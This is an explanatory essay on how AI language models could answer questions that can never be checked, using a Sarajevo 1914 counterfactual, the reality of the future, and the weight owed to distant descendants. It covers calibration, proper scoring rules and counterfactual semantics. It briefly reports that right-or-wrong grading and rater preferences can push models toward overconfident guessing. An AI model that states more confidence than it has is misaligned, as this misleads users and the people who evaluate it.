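# How AI systems should answer questions that can never be resolved or checked

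## What an uncheckable question is, and why ordinary scoring fails on it

An uncheckable question is a question whose answer no one asking it will ever be able to compare with an observed outcome, a proof or an agreed record. Historians, philosophers and legislators have always argued over such questions, and people now also put them to AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three examples:

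- Would a general European war have broken out by 1920 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914?
- Are past, present and future equally real?
- How much should the welfare of people living 10,000 years from now weigh against the welfare of people alive today?

A question is uncheckable when nobody can compare an answer to it with an outcome, a proof or a record. Tomorrow's rainfall in Lisbon and the product of 17 and 23 are both checkable. Historians can read every telegram of July 1914, but they can't watch that summer again with the archduke alive to see whether war would still break out. People who think that only the present exists will generally expect the same clock readings and photographs as people who think that 1914 is as real as today. A survey can measure how much weight people give to their distant descendants, but not how much they should give.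 Some uncheckable questions may have no true answer at all.

The difference matters for AI because developers mostly improve and test their models by comparing answers with something.

### How a language model learns to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, as learning the distribution of language in a large body of text. In practice, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After enough training, a model can continue the words "Had Franz Ferdinand lived" in the manner of the books that discuss the matter. Training does not depend on whether those books are right. Even text without errors would not produce a model without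 errors. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of example conversations that show the sort of answer they want. Someone has to write or choose those examples, including any about whether the future is real.

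The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from raters, who are people or other models that compare or grade answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and use its predictions as the reward for the main model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places RLHF in a wider family of techniques for training on preferences, some of which skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. A rater can compare two essays on Sarajevo as easily as two explanations of long division, so this kind of training can be applied to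 uncheckable questions, but there the reward can reflect only the rater's preference.

The reward can also come from an automatic check. A program compares a number with an answer key, runs code against tests, or verifies every step of a proof. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming depends on this kind of training, but it can't be used for the Sarajevo question because the program would have nothing to compare the answer with.

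### Credence and calibration

A credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person or model gives a claim. A language model will give one when asked. To judge whether these numbers can be trusted, researchers usually measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 70% of the claims she makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, because any single claim is either true or false.

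The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 it states 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

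*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of measurement for eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Across the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they gave 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%.

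A model can be well calibrated without being informative. If half the claims in a true-or-false quiz are true, a model that answers "50%" every time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its answers don't help anyone tell which claims are true. So researchers also score forecasts one by one.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the credence she actually holds. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, the expected scores for different reports are as follows.

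| Report | Score if it happens (chance 0.7) | Score if it does not (chance 0.3) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. Exaggerating lowers the penalty a little when the event happens but raises it a lot when it doesn't. In general, if the true chance is p and the report is r, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, but she can make the second zero by reporting p.

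The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who is 70% sure would be penalised 0.42 on average for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so the rule would push forecasters towards false certainty. Right-or-wrong grading has a similar defect. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, more than an honest admission of ignorance. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists right-or-wrong rewards during reinforcement learning among the causes of poor calibration.

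When outcomes exist, a proper scoring rule can reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a model to answer a forecasting question, attach a probability p to its answer, and expect a reward of −(1 − p)² if the answer is correct and −1 − p² if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 0.5 scores −1.25. Under this rule, the model does best by choosing the answer it considers most likely and stating its real credence in it.

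### Taking away the outcome

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to the claim that a general European war would have come by 1920 without the assassination. Its Brier score is 0.09 if the war would have come and 0.49 if it would not, but we can't find out which score applies. We can't rely on the average score of 0.21 either, because that figure assumes the true chance is 0.7.

Adding more questions does not help. If a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred historical counterfactuals, computing ECE requires the share that are true. That share could be anything from none to all, so the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.7. Claims about the reality of the future have the same problem. For the welfare of distant people, it is not even obvious what the missing quantity would be, since the question is how much weight to give their welfare, not how probable an event is.

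If a developer substituted the model's own credence for the missing chance and trained on the resulting expected score, the training would push the model toward certainty. The expected score for a report of r is r(1 − r), which is 0.21 at 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at 1.0, and lower scores are better.

Another fix is to score the answer against somebody's verdict, such as the majority view of a panel of historians, instead of the outcome. The formula then works again, but the best report becomes the probability that the panel will say yes, which is different from the probability of war. That probability may still be useful if the panel is good. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that direct scoring against the truth is better whenever the truth is available.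 Under direct scoring, honesty is the best policy whatever anyone else reports, but once the reward depends on other people's answers, each respondent has a reason to think about what the others will say.

### Unsettled questions and uncheckable ones

Many questions without an answer today are merely unsettled: nobody knows yet, but somebody may find out. Proper scoring survives this surprisingly well. As Lehmann notes, multiplying a proper scoring rule by a constant leaves it proper, and a small chance of checking acts as such a constant. If there is one chance in twenty that anyone will ever look up the outcome, the average penalties in the table shrink from 0.21 and 0.25 to 0.0105 and 0.0125, and honesty still wins. Lehmann's example is a set of ten scientific studies: a sponsor can reward honest opinions on whether each would replicate so long as there is a chance that someone will repeat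 at least one of them. At a chance of exactly zero, every report has the same expected penalty, namely none. (With human forecasters a tiny incentive may not repay the effort of thinking hard, so the practical limit comes sooner.)

A long-range forecast can be uncheckable for the people asking about it, even though the answer will eventually be known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, which no one asking now will live to find out. The same paper counts the effects of government policies among "unresolvable" questions, because only one course of events ever takes place.

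It also explains why a similar but checkable question is a poor replacement for a counterfactual one. A forecaster could predict deaths from COVID-19 if a government mandates masks and deaths if it does not, and one of the two predictions would eventually be scored. But governments may be more likely to impose mandates when deaths are already high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could honestly predict more deaths with the mandate than without it.

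Open problems in mathematics are checkable, even when nobody can yet answer them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of them being solved within a few months, by AI systems alone or by people with heavy AI assistance. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the conjecture, which bears on the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. For 167 years nobody knew whether it was true, but mathematicians knew what would settle it.

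Computers can do part of the checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. Of these, 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is possible only where others can identify errors. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, each problem comes with a program that can test a proposed answer, so the check exists before anyone has a solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows of plus and minus ones in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. Testing a candidate takes only routine arithmetic, but finding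 one was an open problem until August 2026, when Epoch AI marked it as solved by AI.

Work on evaluating AI with hard questions has tended to use checkable ones. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UQ*, a benchmark of unsolved questions, by filtering about three million unanswered posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange down to 500. Among other filters, a language model had to judge in three separate runs that each question was solvable in principle and that its true answer was "objective and verifiable". That filter would probably have removed all three of the examples above. In forecasting research, the instructions for vetting questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) require that people can expect to learn something between now and the date when the question resolves, but the Sarajevo question has no such date.

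### The model answers anyway

A chatbot asked the Sarajevo question might still respond with a confident essay on the alliance system, a survey of what historians think, a bare "60%", or a polite refusal. Training has made each of these responses more or less likely, whether or not the developer considered counterfactual history.

Any confidence expressed in the reply has the same origin. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The paper advocates a rival kind of model, and the results of Michael and colleagues suggest that its claim is too sweeping. In their age-at-death test, the stated confidence of the stronger models closely tracked the real probabilities. But this correlation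 could be detected only because life tables exist. The usual corrections also need known answers. For example, developers can rescale a model's probabilities to fit the known answers to a set of questions the model has not seen.

No such file exists for the Sarajevo question, but there are plenty of rater preferences. Michael and colleagues warn that if users like confident assurance, RLHF may teach models to supply it. Their own study left out 54 replies like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they hadn't decided in advance how to score them. With a checkable question, an evaluator can discover afterwards that 88% should have been 79%. But if a reward model scores "almost certainly" slightly higher than "probably" in answers about 1914, the wording will drift toward "almost certainly", and no later comparison with the facts will expose the drift.

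## Sorting questions by why they cannot be settled

The first step with an uncheckable question is to ask why nobody can settle it. The question may have a true answer that is out of reach, or it may have no true answer at all. An AI system has to know which before choosing between "probably" and "almost certainly" for a claim about 1914, because the difference determines what a credence would mean.

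The philosopher Robert Stalnaker illustrated the difference with two stories, which Alan Hájek quotes in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it was heads and Tweedledum is sure it was tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the other, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the pair argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little temptation to say that either of them must be right in this case.

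A credence of 0.5 that a tossed coin landed heads expresses ordinary ignorance of the result. If the coin was never tossed, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. A question is indeterminate when the facts and the meanings of its words do not fix a true answer. Answering such a question with "50%" wrongly implies that it has an answer and that better evidence could change the number.

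### What "would have" means

A counterfactual is a claim of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened", where A did not happen. Most philosophers start from accounts that Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, which use possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. Roughly, as Hájek puts it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, these accounts hold that a counterfactual is true if and only if B is true in the worlds most similar to ours where A is true. For Sarajevo, we would check whether a general war occurs by 1920 in the worlds most like ours where the archduke survives.

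A naive test of which world is most similar to ours can give the wrong answer. The philosopher Kit Fine imagined that President Nixon had a button for launching nuclear missiles. If he had pressed it, there would surely have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so the test picks the short circuit. The same test would bias the answer to the Sarajevo question toward war, because a world with a great war in 1914 looks more like ours than a world without one.

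Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking what counts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. In practice, this means keeping history fixed until just before the shots, making one small change, and letting events run on under the usual laws.

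The ranking has counterexamples too. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It is natural to say you would have won if you had bet, which keeps the result of the toss fixed even though it came after the imagined bet. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. A historian imagining that the assassination never happened must likewise choose whether to keep a bad harvest in 1916 that the assassination had no part in causing.

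### Must one of "would" and "would not" be true?

The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains that there seems to be no reason to count the world where both are Italian as closer to ours than the world where both are French. For Lewis, a "would" claim is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds, so "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false. Stalnaker assumes a single closest world, so one of the two sentences must be true, but it is indeterminate which one when nothing picks out that world.

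Ordinary speech supports Stalnaker. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis conceded that denying both sentences sounds like a contradiction. Likewise, "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" seems to mean the same as "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off", as expected if denying "would pass" amounts to asserting "would fail".

Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, argue that this evidence is misleading. "No student thinks they passed" also sounds equivalent to "Every student thinks they failed", but it isn't, because people can have no opinion. A typical two-year-old, for example, thinks neither that Homer was a real person nor that he wasn't. They also describe 100 identical fair coins that nobody ever flips. If either "would" or "would not" must be true for each coin, there is a true list of how all 100 would have landed, although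 nothing about the coins or the rest of the world accounts for the differences. Some philosophers accept conclusions of this kind. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* defends Stalnaker's principle and argues that it rules out physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the others.

This affects how to read a model's credences. If exactly one of the two claims must be true, a model with a credence of 0.6 that war would have come should have a credence of 0.4 that it would not. If both can be false, the two credences can add up to less than 1 without error. A bare "no" is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could mean that peace would have lasted or only that war was not bound to come.

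### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

Hájek takes the worry about chance further, arguing that most of the counterfactuals people utter are false. If an untossed coin might have landed tails, he says, then it is false that it would have landed heads, however heavily the coin favours heads. Quantum mechanics gives nearly every ordinary event a tiny chance of going otherwise, so there is a tiny chance that a person who jumps will not come down. He concludes that "if I jumped, I would come down" is false.

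Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome, if it is below 1, does not make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads, and that this chance makes it true that the coin would land heads on any given toss. Then in a run of 100 million tosses, it would land heads every time. But the chance of that is 0.999999 to the power of 100 million, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule the coin would not land heads every time. A long enough run of tosses produces the same contradiction for any threshold below 1.

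Philosophers resist this argument in several ways. Leitgeb, in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, counts a counterfactual as true or approximately true when the relevant chance is very high. If a chance below 1 can count as very high, then "B would happen" and "C would happen" no longer guarantee "B and C would both happen". Karen Lewis argues that in everyday conversation we ignore freak quantum events. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that basic, unobservable facts called counterfacts make counterfactuals true. Hájek himself thinks that most false counterfactuals are still fine to assert.

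Hájek's view applies to the Sarajevo question without any appeal to freak quantum events. If peace had even a one-in-ten chance, then on his view it is false that war would have come. A grader who applied it strictly would mark down both the best and the worst historians for saying "would".

These theories imply different credences that a fair coin nobody tosses would have landed heads. If there is a hidden fact about how it would have landed, 0.5 is reasonable. If Hájek is right, the credence in heads should be near 0, and so should the credence in tails. If the matter is indeterminate, no number represents it well. But all sides can agree that the coin would have had a 0.5 chance of landing heads.

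### Replacing "would" with a chance

So the practical remedy is to ask for a chance. On the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia, "if A had happened, the chance of B would have been x" is true when the objective chance of B given A was x shortly before it was settled that A would not happen. For Sarajevo:

chance of war if the archduke survives = chance, just before the shots, of (general war by 1920, given that he survives)

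"Shortly before" has no exact definition. This hardly matters for an assassination, which happens at a particular moment, but it matters a great deal for "if Germany had been a democracy", which doesn't refer to a single moment.

Here, a credence is about how large a chance was. Suppose one historian is certain that the chance of war was 0.6, and another thinks it equally likely that the chance was 0.3 or 0.9. Both would report 0.6, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, but evidence from a newly opened archive could change the second historian's estimate a lot.

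European politics may not have had an exact chance of war in the way that a radium atom has an exact chance of decaying within an hour. No theory of international relations supplies one. If the world is deterministic, each fully specified version of Europe leads either to war or to peace, and "the archduke survives" is true of a vast number of slightly different versions. The chance of war would then be the share of those versions that lead to war, which depends on how one weights them. Researchers can rerun a simulated world and count the outcomes, but they cannot rerun Europe. The facts may not favour a probability of 0.55 over 0.6, even though 0.05 would be plainly wrong.

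### Tests for a disciplined counterfactual

Historians can still tell careful counterfactuals from careless ones. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, proposed six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996):

1. Clarity: specify what changes and what is supposed to follow from it.
2. Logical consistency: the assumptions that link the change to the result must fit with one another and with the change itself.
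3. Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule: alter as few well-established facts as possible. Giving Napoleon missiles fails this test.
4. Theoretical consistency: the links must agree with well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they must also agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
6. Projectability: the generalisations behind the links must have consequences that someone can test in the actual world.

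The economic historian Robert Fogel's work on American growth without railways is the standard example of failing the second test. Fogel supposed that other technologies, including the car, would have arrived earlier in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars that early could have built railways too.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, revises the list. International relations has few well-established laws, so he accepts narrower generalisations and other kinds of evidence, such as documents showing what leaders intended. He also prefers short chains of events because the probabilities of the steps multiply, so five steps with a probability of 0.8 each give the whole chain a probability of only 0.33. Finally, he asks whether something else would have returned history to its actual course. McGeorge Bundy,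 President Kennedy's national security adviser, compared the attack on an American base that preceded escalation in Vietnam to a streetcar, because another would soon have come along.

Virmajoki, in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), doubts that the tests can do all that Tetlock and Belkin wanted. A far-fetched change can still reveal a cause, so minimal rewriting is useful but not always necessary. The generalisations are also hard to test, because a prediction can fail when a side assumption is wrong. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that "each school of thought can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals". Virmajoki accepts this and would map the histories that each theory allows. Someone grading a model's answers can therefore use the tests more reliably to identify bad arguments than to choose among good ones.

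### The Sarajevo question worked through

Levy points out that Franz Ferdinand could have survived his visit to Sarajevo in several ways. The assassin, Gavrilo Princip, might have missed both the archduke and his wife, Sophie, or killed only her. He might never have fired after the earlier bomb attack, or there might have been no plot. Sophie's death would have left Austria-Hungary with a grievance against Serbia that an uneventful visit would not have, so this example assumes that Princip fires and misses both. Here, "general war" means a war involving at least Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and France, and "by 1920" means before the end of that year.

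Some parts of the question are matters of evidence:

- Alliance commitments. Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack, and France and Russia had promised to help each other against a German one. Britain had no binding promise to fight for France. These arrangements were in force whether or not Princip hit his target.
- Mobilisation plans. Germany's plan for a war on two fronts was to attack France quickly, through Belgium, while Russia was still assembling its army. A war between Austria-Hungary and Russia would therefore have been hard to contain.
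- The rate of earlier crises. The great powers went through four serious ones between 1905 and 1913: two over Morocco, one over Bosnia and one over the Balkan Wars. None led to a general war. At that rate, one would expect about three more between July 1914 and the end of 1920.
- The archduke's own views. He had advised against war with Serbia, and he would still have been alive to do so.

The chance that any one crisis would have become a general war is the hardest part to estimate. Four crises passed without such a war, which suggests that the chance was fairly low. The July 1914 crisis did lead to one, and although it does not happen in the altered history, it still shows how these governments could behave under pressure. How much weight to give it is a matter of judgement.

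Lebow and Levy disagree about whether Russia's growing strength was making war more or less likely. Lebow (2009) treats the origins of the war as contingent. In work that Levy discusses, he argued that by 1917 Russia's strength would have forced Germany to give up its plan of attack and adopt a more defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had a strong motive to fight before it happened. To choose between these arguments, Levy would first ask whether the other conditions that favoured war in 1914 were likely to persist or recur over the next two or three years.

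An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose three crises are expected and each has the same independent chance s of becoming a general war. The chance of at least one such war is then 1 − (1 − s)³. Let s be 0.1 if Lebow is right and 0.3 if Levy is right.

| Assumption | Chance of general war by the end of 1920 |
|---|---|
| Lebow is right (s = 0.1) | 27% |
| Levy is right (s = 0.3) | 66% |
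| Equal credence in each | 46% |
| 80% credence in Levy, 20% in Lebow | 58% |
| Equal credence in each, but four crises | 55% |

A historian can dispute every input here, which is more than anyone can do with a bare "60%".

What remains is indeterminate. "If he had survived" and "general war" would have been too loose to have one answer without the choices at the start. More exact wording fixes that problem, but it can't supply the outcome of a chancy process that never ran. The table gives only the chances of each outcome, and unless there are counterfacts of the kind Stefánsson proposes, there is no further fact to find.

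### Is the future real? Three diagnoses

Eternalists hold that past, present and future are equally real, while presentists hold that only the present exists. Their dispute doesn't involve an altered history, so a chance can't stand in for the answer. It might be any of three kinds of dispute.

There might be a fact about whether next year's events are as real as today's, even though no instrument can detect it. If so, a credence about the question is an ordinary degree of belief, and arguments can change it. For example, according to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now, and physics gives no reason to prefer one observer's "now". A presentist, who believes only the present is real, can add a privileged "now" that no experiment detects, but this makes the theory more complicated. That counts somewhat in favour of eternalism,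 the view that past, present and future events are equally real, without settling the matter.

The dispute might instead be about words. A presentist says that dinosaurs do not exist, and an eternalist says that they do. One way to check whether the dispute is verbal is to have both sides restate their views without the word "exist". Both agree that dinosaurs once lived and that none are alive now. If no disagreement remains, they were only using "exist" differently, much as people use "sandwich" differently when they argue about hot dogs. The only thing left to assign a credence to would then be how people use the word, which a linguist can study. Many presentists insist that they still disagree with eternalists about what reality ultimately includes. Their critics answer that this only replaces "exist" with "reality" and "ultimately".

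There might also be no fact at all, even once everyone has agreed on how to use the words. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) gives the example of a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation. Even if we know everything about how the pattern behaves, there may be no answer to whether it is alive. If whether the future is real is a question of this kind, no credence in eternalism is correct.

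Someone unsure whether there is a fact about eternalism can assign 0.45 to its being true, 0.25 to its being false and 0.3 to there being no fact either way. Reporting only "64% for eternalism" (0.45 out of the remaining 0.7) would hide the possibility that the question has no answer.

### Unverifiable does not mean unknowable

People may be able to know the answer to a question that nobody can check. Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) considers the hypothesis that the universe came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils, old newspapers and people who seem to remember a longer past. No observation could refute this, because the hypothesis predicts exactly the evidence we have. Yet almost everyone would claim to know that it is false.

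*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, uses this example along with others. Stars that have moved beyond the reach of our telescopes still exist, and no leprechaun appeared in the writer's bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. If we know such things, some unverifiable claims are knowable. The usual explanation of how we know them is that we prefer theories that explain a lot with few arbitrary assumptions. The theory that the universe is five minutes old gets its predictions only by copying them from the theory that it is old, and it doesn't explain why everything looks older.

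A thorough sceptic replies that we do not know these things at all. On this view, we find the old universe simpler and more convenient to believe in, but nothing guarantees that the truth is simple. This reply is consistent, but it undermines most of our beliefs about the past, including those about the July crisis, so it gives no special reason to distrust metaphysics.

A more moderate sceptic accepts that we know the universe is old but denies that this helps with hard questions. Hardly anyone takes the five-minute universe seriously, whereas surveys of philosophers show that they remain divided about time. Preferring simple explanations has also worked well in science and detective work, where people can check the results, but the parties to a metaphysical dispute often disagree about which theory is simpler. This seems to me the better objection, but it doesn't refute the main point,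 which is that each question needs its own assessment. A model that answered "nobody can know" to every uncheckable question would be wrong about the five-minute universe, which deserves a credence very close to 0.

### How much the distant future should count

Part of the question about people living 10,000 years from now is arithmetic, which is easy to check. If we discount welfare by 1% a year, a unit of welfare in 10,000 years counts for about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a unit today. At 0.1% a year it counts for about 0.00005, and with no discounting it counts in full. Choosing the rate is harder, and what a credence in any answer means depends on what makes moral claims true, if anything does.

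Moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a credence of 0.7 that distant welfare counts in full is a degree of belief in such a fact, just as it would be for a hidden fact about time. All of humanity could then reflect on the question for centuries and still get it wrong.

Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts. On one common version, a moral claim is true for a group if its members would endorse it after careful reflection. A credence of 0.7 in the claim then means being 70% confident that they would endorse it, and two groups could reach different answers without either being mistaken. On other versions, moral claims are neither true nor false, and someone could at most use a number to express how firmly they are committed to a policy.

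Bentham's Bulldog argues that the answers would be easier for an AI to find if they depended on our attitudes, because we can verify what people would care about in particular hypothetical settings. That is true of only some settings. Researchers can give 200 people good arguments over a weekend and record what they conclude, but can't observe what humanity would conclude with unlimited time, full information and no bullying. The question of what we would endorse on reflection is itself counterfactual and has all the problems of the Sarajevo question. Somebody has to specify who "we" are and what counts as reflection, and the outcome may depend on the order in which people hear the arguments.

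Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks this dependence on people may be fundamental. He says much of philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, we ask what moral practices that work tolerably well among neighbours imply about using pigs in medical experiments. He thinks it plausible that no single extension is objectively correct, that the one we would want is complicated and specific to humans, and that we don't understand it well ourselves. If so, teaching an AI to do philosophy would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. He expects this to apply to some questions outside ethics too, such as whether our old concepts still apply after science has changed our picture of the world.

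Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that there is a correct way to do all this. He also accepts that different people might extend the same concepts differently, which raises the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow. He doesn't think consensus would settle the matter, because we can find out what philosophers have come to agree on without finding out whether they are right. If his suspicion is correct, a credence about the distant future is incomplete until we specify whose reflection it is about. Nobody can check whether he is correct, either. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about the theory that moral facts are facts about our idealised attitudes, arguing that anyone who claims to know the theory is true is claiming to know something unverifiable.

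The table below sorts the questions by the reason nobody can settle them. A question can belong in several rows until someone decides which reason applies.

| Question type | Why nobody can settle it | What a credence means | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical counterfactual with "would" | The altered history never ran, and there may be no fact about how it would have gone | Belief in a hidden counterfact, if there are any; otherwise unclear | Whether the question is specific enough; whether the assumptions fit together |
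| Historical counterfactual restated as a chance | Nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes | An estimate of the chance, with some uncertainty about its size | Treaties, war plans, rates of similar events, the arithmetic |
| Metaphysics, hidden fact | Every rival view predicts the same observations | Ordinary degree of belief | Validity of arguments; fit with physics |
| Metaphysics, dispute about words | The parties use a key word differently | Belief about how people use the word | Actual usage; whether disagreement survives without the word |
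| Metaphysics, no fact | Neither the world nor the words fix an answer | Nothing, except as a credence that there is no fact | Whether the facts that everyone accepts leave anything over to decide |
| Long-range values, if there are moral facts | No observation reveals the moral facts | Degree of belief in a moral fact | Factual premises, consistency, consequences such as those of a discount rate |
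| Long-range values, if they depend on a group's reflection | Nobody can carry out the ideal reflection, and it may have no single result | A prediction of what a named group would endorse | What real people conclude after limited deliberation |

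## Deciding what a good answer should contain

Before anyone can train or grade a model on uncheckable questions, someone has to write down what a good answer should contain. For a checkable question this is the right answer, but for an uncheckable one the writer has to choose among at least six forms of answer. The table gives an example of each, with invented figures.

| Form | War without the assassination | Are all times equally real? | People 10,000 years from now |
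|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | "Nobody can know." | "Philosophers haven't settled this." | "That is for you to decide." |
| List the positions | War was coming anyway; war was an accident of July 1914 | Eternalism; presentism; no fact either way | Full weight; reduced weight; no weight |
| List them with their support | The same, with who holds each view and on what evidence | The same | The same |
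| State a credence | "About 55%." | "0.45 yes, 0.25 no, 0.3 that there is no fact." | "0.7 that they count in full." |
| Give a view with reasons | "Probably war, because the alliances and war plans would have remained." | "Yes, because relativity gives no reason to single out one present." | "Full weight, because a person's date of birth doesn't matter morally." |
| Answer conditionally | "27% if Russia's growth would have made Germany cautious, 66% if it would have tempted Germany to strike." | "If physics describes everything there is, probably yes." | "At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, about 0.00005 of full weight." |

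Declining to answer is the safest option, since "nobody can know" can't exaggerate the chance of war. But the reply is the same whether the evidence points to 5% or 95%, and it leaves out the treaties and war plans that the reader could have used. Listing the positions gives the reader more information, but someone still has to choose which ones to include, and "some historians think so, others disagree" suggests an even split whether or not there is one. Adding the support for each view corrects that impression. The writer then has to decide what counts as support, because a popular view can have poor evidence behind it.

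For the Sarajevo question, a conditional answer with a credence attached seems best. Readers can weight the two figures in the table by their own confidence in each view of Russia's growth, without relying on the model's. But five yes-or-no conditions would produce 32 answers, more than most readers want, so the model has to choose the one or two conditions that matter most.

If the question is whether the future is real, a conditional answer helps only if the condition is easier to judge than the conclusion. "If the future exists, then it is real" is true but useless because the condition restates the conclusion. A view with reasons may be more useful, because the reader can examine the argument from relativity that the future is real. But a language model can argue just as fluently for presentism, the view that only the present exists, so the answer should include the best objection to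 whichever side it takes. A single probability is the weakest choice because it doesn't convey the possibility that there is no fact of the matter.

A model that gives its own view on how much the distant future matters risks replacing the reader's values with its own. A conditional answer avoids this, and it can also separate the chance that future people won't exist from the view that they matter less, which people often confuse. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 0.00005. A 0.1% annual discount rate gives the welfare of people living 10,000 years from now the same weight. Someone can accept the extinction risk as a reason to expect fewer future people and still reject the idea that those who do live will matter less. Explaining this distinction is helpful even if the answer never names a discount rate.

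### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It uses the document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, so the constitution works partly as instructions to raters. Under its standard of honesty, Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not be vague merely to avoid controversy. On contested political questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information and not volunteer an opinion.

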